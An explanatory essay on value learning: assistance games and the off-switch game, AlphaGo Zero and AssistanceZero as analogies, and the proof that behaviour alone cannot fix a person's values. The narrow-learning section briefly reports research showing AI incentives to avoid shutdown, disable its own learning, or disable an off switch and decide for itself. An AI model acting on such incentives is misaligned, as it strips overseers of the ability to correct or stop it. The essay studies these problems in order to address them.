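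### How assistance games work

An assistance game makes the interaction between the person and the AI part of the problem to be solved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a game between a human and a robot. (According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, researchers later renamed these games because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory.) At each step, both players observe the state, choose actions, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human also knows this distribution. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

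With ordinary IRL, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is to get the human what the human wants, so it learns to bring them coffee.

The human also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the human chose them as if working alone, infers only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes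 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best policy if the human acts as though the robot were absent. The example shows that a human who wants to help the robot learn should not act that way.

#### Why uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a single decision. A robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

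Suppose the scheduling AI wants to move the person's three o'clock call to make room for the appointment. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the person would welcome this, with a value of 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it would offend an important client, with a value of −40. Moving the call without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the AI asks first, and the person always decides correctly, the call is moved only when that would be welcome, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 higher than without asking.

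The general result, for a human who always decides correctly, is that the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. In the example it is the smaller of 9 and 4. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by asking.

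The person may decide wrongly. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 13e, and the AI does better to act alone once e exceeds about 31 per cent. If the AI puts the chance of offence at only 1 per cent, that threshold falls to just under 4 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Their extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because an AI with no idea what the person wants can't choose a plan worth proposing.

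#### Why the AI still needs a model of the person

To learn from an action, the AI needs a model of the planner, which gives the probability that the person would take that action for each possible θ. The game does not supply this model. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve these games and dropped the requirement that the person be rational, but the AI still had to assume something about how the person acts.

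Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on that assumption. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The right shape, which is the one the person wants, needs the next block at the side, while the other can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts 20 per cent confident in the right shape and assumes that the person builds as if alone. The person puts a block at the side. Under the robot's assumption, this move is certain if the person wants the right shape and has a probability of one half if they want the other. Bayes' rule therefore raises the robot's confidence only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it goes on to complete the wrong shape. A block on top would have lowered its confidence. Whenever the robot's initial confidence is below one third, no move by the person will lead it to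 the right shape, however rational it assumes them to be.

If the robot expects the person to choose moves partly to inform it, it will take the side block as a signal and build the right shape. Other researchers have worried that such a robot would be more sensitive to wrong assumptions, since people may not be signalling. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot responds more to what people do whether or not they are signalling, which gives people more control over the outcome.

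### Could narrow learning be enough?

Christiano doubted at first sight that anything short of ambitious value learning could solve the whole problem, because a sufficiently clever machine will make far better long-term plans than people do, and people will want to use those plans. But he also thought that narrow value learning would solve more of the problem than it appears to.

Some subgoals are useful whatever a person ultimately values. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and influence, and better understand what they want. An AI could use its full ability to pursue these goals without settling any hard question about values. People who used such AIs would not have to fall behind less scrupulous competitors, and they could decide later what to do with the resources.

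Christiano also suggested that narrow learning could improve deliberation. Someone deciding how to balance their own welfare against other people's may forget a consideration or lose track of an argument. Those errors interfere with what the person is trying to do at that moment, so an AI could correct them without knowing the right balance. People with good assistants might also form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own, so help with short-term goals could be all they need. This resembles Dai's two-stage procedure, except that the person does the thinking in real life and can change the arrangement at any time.

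One objection is that even a modest goal can give an AI reasons to gain power. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Shah describes a version of the problem specific to narrow learning. If an AI updates its estimate of the reward as it learns but always maximises the current estimate, it has a reason to disable its own learning, because a later estimate would lead it to act in ways that score worse on the current one. Shah agreed with a reader that uncertainty about the reward could help. But the off-switch calculation shows that the benefit shrinks as the AI grows more confident or the person looks less reliable by comparison, and both seem likely as AI systems improve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the AI has another way to learn about the person's goal, it may do better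 to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

A system that learns a person's subgoals can mistake them for things the person wants for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Standard methods of learning a reward from people's choices tend to confuse these two cases, because people choose things partly for what they expect them to lead to.

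Their central example has three states. An ordinary state gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It leads to a means, which gives a reward of −1, and the means leads to an end, which gives a large reward before the cycle starts again. Suppose the end gives 100 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. The cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the AI has learned the correct reward function except that it assigns the means a reward of 5. By that function, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the means earns 5. The AI therefore stays there forever, and the person loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. A scheduling assistant that had learned to value meetings for their own sake might similarly fill the calendar with them, but the person would soon notice and complain. The AI in the example gets no further feedback, so the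 result is most worrying for narrow methods that learn a reward once and then optimise it without supervision.

Feedback also has limits, because people may be unable to judge what the AI has done. Shah was fairly optimistic about this because he thought that if the only questions left were too hard for people to answer, the AI would probably have learned the simpler parts of what they want, including enough to avoid a catastrophe. Better AI tools could also help people understand what they were judging. But Shah's argument assumes that the hard questions come last and that people recognise them as hard. If someone approves a plan without noticing a flaw, they don't know that their feedback is wrong, and the AI learns that the plan was good.

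### What current assistants do

Current AI assistants are in the narrow row of the grid. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), developers usually build them by training a model to predict text, fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first two stages are forms of imitation learning, and the finished assistant follows instructions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rating one reply at a time discourages an assistant from asking questions or hedging, so it has little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. They propose assistance games as a replacement and tested one with people building houses in Minecraft.

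Other researchers are adding part of the assistance-game approach to language models. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes training an assistant to choose between asking a question, giving one answer and giving several, according to penalties supplied with each request. The program in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra training. It has a language model list several things the user might mean, simulate the user's answer to a possible question, and estimate how much better the final result would be. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the trouble of reading and answering the question. If the user can easily correct the result, the program often acts without asking, as a good secretary might with a calendar entry but not with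 an email to a client.

In simulated household tasks, this program satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the program may do less well with real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models on ambiguous questions. These models asked for few clarifications, and generally asked for even fewer when set to reason for longer.

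## What the comparison with AlphaGo Zero shows

The AlphaGo Zero search procedure that Shah compared to Dai's hardcoded structure is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses a move by simulating many continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. The comparison is one sentence in Shah's reply under *What is ambitious value learning?*, and he did not explain why he thought it mediocre. We can still examine it in detail because AlphaGo Zero's designers published what they fixed in advance, what the program learned and how well it played.

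### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes in a position s, together with the last few positions before it, and produces two outputs:

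(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights. The first output, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play through a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

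Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, P is the probability that the network gave it, and N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already taken it. The sum adds up the simulations for all moves b from that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position, 80 by move A and 20 by move B. Move A has an average value of 0.20 and a network probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.26. Move B has an average value of 0.18 and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.18 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.28. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has a slightly higher average value so far. If B's average value stays lower, the simulations go back to A, because the second part of B's score shrinks with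 every visit to B. In the long run, the average values affect the choice of move more than the network's initial probabilities do.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the result into Q for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, these are each move's share of the visits, or 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B in the example. After that, the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues report that moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using the network's own p, so they train p to match π.

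At the end of the game, the scoring rule determines the winner. This gives every recorded position a result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

If the network values a position at 0.2 and the player loses, the first term is 1.44, compared with 0.64 if the player wins. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance details of particular games.

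A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only by winning more than 55 per cent.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time, so with a gap of 2,130 the network alone would almost never beat the full program. This comparison understates how much the program depends on search, because search also produced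 the targets the network learned from.

### What the designers fixed

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave the program. It included the legal moves in each position, the position each move would lead to, when a game was over, and how to score it. Even the scoring rule required a choice, because human rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The designers used the more precise Tromp–Taylor rules for training and Chinese rules for official matches. They also matched the network's layout to the grid of the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

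The designers also wrote the search procedure, including the formula for choosing branches and the use of visit counts as targets. They left out heuristics that earlier Go programs used, such as a ban on filling in one's own "eyes" (the enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive). All other information about good play was in the weights. During training, the program rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences, then began to play variations new to professionals more often.

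Shah did not say which part of this system corresponds to which part of value learning, but the natural mapping is as follows.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Ambitious value learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Model of what can happen** | The rules of Go | A model of the world |
| **Data** | Games against itself | Human behaviour, real or simulated |
| **What the system learns** | The network's weights | The utility function |
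| **Fixed procedure for learning** | MCTS | A rule for separating values from mistakes |
| **Independent test of success** | The winner under the scoring rule | None |

In Shah's comparison, MCTS stands for the procedure the AI uses to infer the utility function. An AI that had already learned the function might also use MCTS to decide how to maximise it, but the comparison is not about that use.

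### Where the comparison holds

A fixed procedure can organise learning without containing the answer. The code for MCTS, AlphaGo Zero's search procedure, doesn't mention corner sequences, and a programmer would not learn to play Go well by reading it. MCTS takes a page to describe, while nobody has written down how to play Go at a superhuman level. So a rule for finding an answer can be easier to write than the answer itself, although the commenter expected the two to be equally hard in the case of values. Dai's procedure similarly contains no statement about what anybody values. Under it, the AI asks how a person wants to live and learns from the lives that follow.

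### Where it fails

Suppose a programming error made AlphaGo Zero's search favour weak moves. The network would learn to copy them, and both sides in self-play would play badly. But the scoring rule does not depend on the search, so it would still determine the winner of each game, and the designers would notice the problem when the program lost to other Go programs. They also used game results to tune the search's numerical settings automatically.

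In the dessert example, the designer's choice of w, the weight of a morning statement, decided whether the AI served cake or fruit. Each of the two possible AIs succeeds completely by the utility function it has inferred, and no contest between them would show which function is right. To score the result, the designer would already need to know what the person wants.

The designer could ask the person at the end of the year whether they are glad of all the fruit. This might be sensible, but treating the answer as the final score assumes that people judge correctly at the end of a year. This assumption is another mistake model, and the person's answer can't show whether it is a good one. Some crude errors are still easy to catch. For example, almost anyone would reject a structure that implied that the procrastinating student enjoys missing deadlines. Such checks rely on judgements that people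 already make with confidence, so they help least with the unfamiliar, long-term decisions for which ambitious value learning is meant.

The difference is clearer if the AI has unlimited computing power, as Shah assumes. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this kind of search converges on optimal play as the number of simulations grows. A poor choice of c slows the program down, but enough simulations make up for it, whereas no amount of computation or data makes up for a wrong choice of w.

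AlphaGo Zero's designers also ran an experiment that bears on Christiano's point about prediction and imitation. They trained a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The designers knew that many of AlphaGo Zero's departures from human play were improvements because the program won. An AI that serves fruit every night also departs from what the person would have done, but there is no result comparable to a win to show whether the departure was an improvement.

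Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested in DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero that similar techniques might work for protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. In each of these problems, people can measure the outcome without first settling what they value.

### Could the AI learn the structure too?

If a hardcoded mistake model might be wrong, the AI could learn one instead. Game-playing programs have moved from hardcoded rules towards learned models in a similar way. AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of Go to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, used a learned model for all three.

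MuZero converts what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. One learned function takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. Another produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. In training, the program runs this model five steps forward and adjusts it to match the actual rewards, the probabilities from its searches, and the results of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

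MuZero still had a hand-written search and an outside measure of success. The real game supplied the legal moves in the current position, the reward it had earned and the winner. MuZero learned how the game works, and every game it played tested its predictions.

MuZero's hidden states can take any form that helps it predict rewards, values and good moves, even if they don't resemble a board. This freedom is harmless because MuZero acts on the predictions, which real play can correct. A value learner with the same freedom could divide a person's behaviour into values and mistakes in whatever way best predicted the behaviour. But the AI would then act on that division, and the person's behaviour doesn't show whether the division is correct.

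Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) also made parts of the search learnable. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, they kept the general structure of MCTS but trained neural networks to decide which branch to simulate, what to record about each position and how to pass results back up the tree. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the learned search solved 84 per cent of levels with 25 simulations per move. A conventional search with the same number of simulations, guided by networks trained in advance and a rule like AlphaGo Zero's, solved about 65 per cent.

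Guez and colleagues trained it by supplying a target move for each position and reinforcing search decisions that made the system more confident in that move. The targets came from a conventional search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved roughly 92 per cent of its levels. The faster system therefore learned from the answers of a slow, hand-written procedure, and those answers could be checked by whether they solved the puzzle.

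*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to rewrite the program code that chooses branches and passes values back. It reported that the resulting procedures transfer to other games without further training. The method is evolutionary, so it needs a score to decide which versions to keep.

Learning a mistake model in this way would require examples in which somebody already knows what the person values. Programmers have such examples for simulated people, and researchers have used them to train neural networks to stand in for a planner. For real people, somebody would have to mark which actions were mistakes. The AI could then generalise from those marks to new cases, which might improve on a simple formula. But the marks would serve the same purpose as the hardcoded rule, and any systematic error in them would pass into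 the learned model.

### Search inside an assistance game

AssistanceZero applies AlphaZero-style search to an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues built it for a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only the person can see the plan of the house to build. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them +1, and each incorrect one −1. There are over 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20.

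#### The two added predictions

AlphaZero's search can't run in this setting without changes. To simulate a continuation, it needs the outcome and reward of each action. In the building game, the outcome depends partly on the person, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave the network two more outputs, or "heads", in addition to move probabilities and a value. One predicts the person's next action, and the search samples the person's actions from it. The other predicts the goal, as a probability for each block type at each location, and the search uses it to calculate expected rewards. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that an empty location should contain stone, placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40 per cent the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant has a reason to wait and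 watch, or work on something it is more sure of.

Laidlaw and colleagues showed the need for two separate predictions when they tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns directly from rewards without a search. The basic version built none of the house on average. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. After much adjustment, PPO built about 7 per cent. AssistanceZero, working with the same simulated person, built 27 per cent and reduced that person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

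Switching off the search after training made no difference to these results, whereas AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 Elo points without it. In the building game, search was useful mainly for training the network.

#### Choosing a model of the person

The simulated person matters because the assistant trains with it for far longer than any real person could play. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real people's actions badly and finished at least 96 per cent of the house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models.

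Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with MCTS, so the simulated person chose human-like actions but favoured those that advanced the plan. This model finished 44 per cent of the house in five minutes. The imitation data came from just 18 sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included a human assistant.

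#### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues used this model of the person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants built in a similar way to current language models. The first learned to predict the actions of a person building a house, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. They made the second by fine-tuning the first on recordings of an expert human assistant.

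In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked in random order alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Participants did not know which assistant they had, and rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Simulated person's block actions | Share of house built by assistant | Mean rating from real people |
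|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on expert help | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

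With 16 participants, the ratings are imprecise, but the gap between 1.7 and 3.1 is much larger than the margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues left out reinforcement learning from human feedback because it is hard to say whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The comparison therefore does not show whether assistance games work better than that method.

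#### Why the success is narrow

AssistanceZero's designers fixed the space of goals, the reward rule and the model of the person. Every goal is an arrangement of blocks, and the examples in training were all houses. A block in the right place earns the same reward whoever puts it there. The assistant therefore can't represent a person's wish to build the roof themselves, or to spend a pleasant afternoon building slowly.

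Any assistance game involves choices of this kind. If the designers leave a goal out, its probability starts at zero and no observation can raise it.

AssistanceZero also had an outside measure of success. The program drew a house from a collection and showed it to the simulated person, so the program could compare the assistant's predictions with the correct plan throughout training. The real participants saw their plan as a translucent outline in the game. They didn't have to work out what they wanted, and there was little reason to ask whether a deliberate choice they made was a mistake about their own values.

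Later work has advanced the theory more than it has widened the range of goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same pair plays repeatedly, but these include an algorithm for the human as well as one for the assistant. In one test in *MindZero* (2026), an AI helper had to infer which two coloured blocks a simulated person wanted to put together.

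Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply their method to language models. Developers would collect written descriptions of tasks, have one language model play a person with one of those tasks, and have a second model judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the simulated user so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. This would cover a far wider range of goals than houses made of blocks. But the judge would still need a description of the goal written before the conversation began, and ambitious value learning was proposed because people can't write such a description of everything they care about.

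## The proof that behaviour alone does not determine values

In the dessert example, one record of behaviour fitted two opposite preferences, and the designer had to choose between them. In a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every record of human behaviour has this problem. Even an AI that knows what a person would do in every possible situation cannot use that knowledge to rule out any reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, which helps with many other learning problems, does not help here.

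### Any values fit any behaviour

In the proof's model, a person acts in an environment with a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks exactly one action for each state. Such a policy can still depend on the past, because a state can include the person's whole history, and a fixed rule can imitate random choice.

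Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π. The AI knows π perfectly, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and it also knows the environment. It has to find the right pair among all the compatible pairs, which are those for which p(R) = π.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

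Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The planner in it is absurd, but an observer who rejects it for that reason is relying on knowledge of people that is not in the record. They connect the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In this case, the observer is trying to derive a reward function, which describes what ought to happen, from facts about behaviour.

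### How much the AI could lose

An AI that does not know R might look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever R turns out to be. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a limit on such policies for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to an AI that does not know human values.

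The limit concerns regret, the value the AI loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Suppose the AI's policy earns a total of V under some reward function R, while the best policy would earn M and the worst would earn m. The AI's regret is M − V. Now suppose the person's real reward function is −R. The best possible total is then −m and the AI earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

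M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. Taking the R for which this gap is widest gives the general result:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose an AI serves dessert on ten evenings, and R is +1 for each fruit and −1 for each cake. Serving fruit every night has a regret of 0 under R but 20 under −R. Alternating between fruit and cake has a regret of 10 under both, half the maximum, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem with the same factor of one half, and gives an example with two states in which the agent can do no better than alternate between them.

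These are worst cases, and the theorem does not assign them a probability. An AI with some reason to think R is more likely than −R can expect to do better by serving fruit, but behaviour alone can't give it that reason.

### Three absurd explanations of one habit

In a simpler version of the dessert example, a person asks for fruit every morning and takes cake every evening. Most people would say that this person wants fruit and gives in to temptation, or that they want cake and like to sound virtuous. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate, that work for any policy.

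| Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent:** follows the same script whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| **Greedy:** takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for asking for fruit in the morning or taking cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Keep the person doing exactly what they do now |
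| **Anti-greedy:** takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for asking for fruit in the morning or taking cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Get the person to ask for cake and take fruit |

Each pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. The person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy explanations, but makes one at every opportunity under the anti-greedy explanation.

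Every sensible explanation also has a negative version. The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function and then does whatever p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel out. For example, the sensible explanation might be that the person wants fruit but is weak-willed in the evenings. Its negative is that the person wants to avoid fruit, asks for it in the morning because they plan backwards, and avoids it in the evening only because their backward planning lapses.

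### Why simplicity does not remove them

Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair of a planner p and a reward function R is a million bits long. A few extra instructions can turn this pair into the indifferent explanation by applying p to R to get the policy, wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward function that is zero everywhere. If these instructions take 200 bits, the indifferent explanation is at most 1,000,200 bits long. The greedy explanation needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a planner that loops through the actions to find the highest reward. The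 anti-greedy explanation also negates that reward function and has the planner choose the lowest reward instead. So all three are close to the minimum length.

The same reasoning applies to (−p, −R), because a program for (p, R) needs only a short extra instruction to reverse the signs. A preference for short programs therefore barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not help. The greedy planner seems wasteful because it runs the whole policy once for every action it considers, but a slightly longer program can recognise this special case and run the policy just once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be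 about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the person is indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorem 1 and the regret bound hold regardless of how simplicity is measured, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language, because program length does. A language could be designed so that the symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every alternative takes a billion symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the conversions described above never add more than c to the length of a pair. They prove that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair, and the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most c. They don't prove that c must be small, though ordinary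 programming languages can express all these operations briefly. To choose a language that favours the sensible explanation, a designer would already have to know what that explanation was.

The remaining step is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. The sensible explanation might instead be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate programs would have to contain it and would be slightly longer. A strict simplicity rule, which halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, would then favour the sensible explanation over them by a large factor.

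Armstrong and Mindermann's first of three arguments for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify the size of this bias for each person and product, along with every other bias. But human behaviour is also very complicated, so the length of the sensible explanation does not show that a shorter one exists.

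Their better argument is that these details go beyond what is in the policy. The policy shows how much a person bids after hearing a number, but not whether the change in the bid is a mistake. People disagree about such things. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their answer after hearing an argument. If several explanations fit the policy equally well, picking one takes extra information. This supports the conjecture, though a short rule nobody has found might still pick the right one.

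The last argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for such a rule for a very long time and failed. This is weak evidence, since people also took a very long time to find simple laws of physics.

Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the negative remains. The sensible explanation and its opposite would still be within c bits of each other, so the choice of programming language could determine which was shorter.

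### Why more experiments do not settle it

In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) uses a chocolate auction to consider how an experiment might distinguish between two explanations for a person's behaviour. Bidders have a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number and describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person's bid moves towards the number.

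Armstrong lists six combinations of biases and preferences that all produce the same bids. The person might have an anchoring bias, or might be fully rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. They might prefer milk chocolate, or might prefer dark and be swayed by the pleasant associations of the word "sweet".

An experimenter could let the person choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers would presumably choose a low one and pay less, while someone who knows they have an anchoring bias might choose the amount they already planned to bid, so that the number wouldn't distort their bid. Even if the person chooses the planned amount, the rational explanation can still fit if it assumes that they also enjoy naming their true valuation when asked to pick a number.

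This sounds contrived only because the reader assumes that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and don't take an odd pleasure in particular numbers. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but the AI won't learn them from the bids, so somebody has to supply them.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. Ideally, designers would need to supply only a few simple ones.

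One example is a poker hand. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

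Suppose that Alice is a program and the AI can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Both take the same action, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. This conclusion relies on the normative assumption that an agent wants whatever its internal calculation is steering towards.

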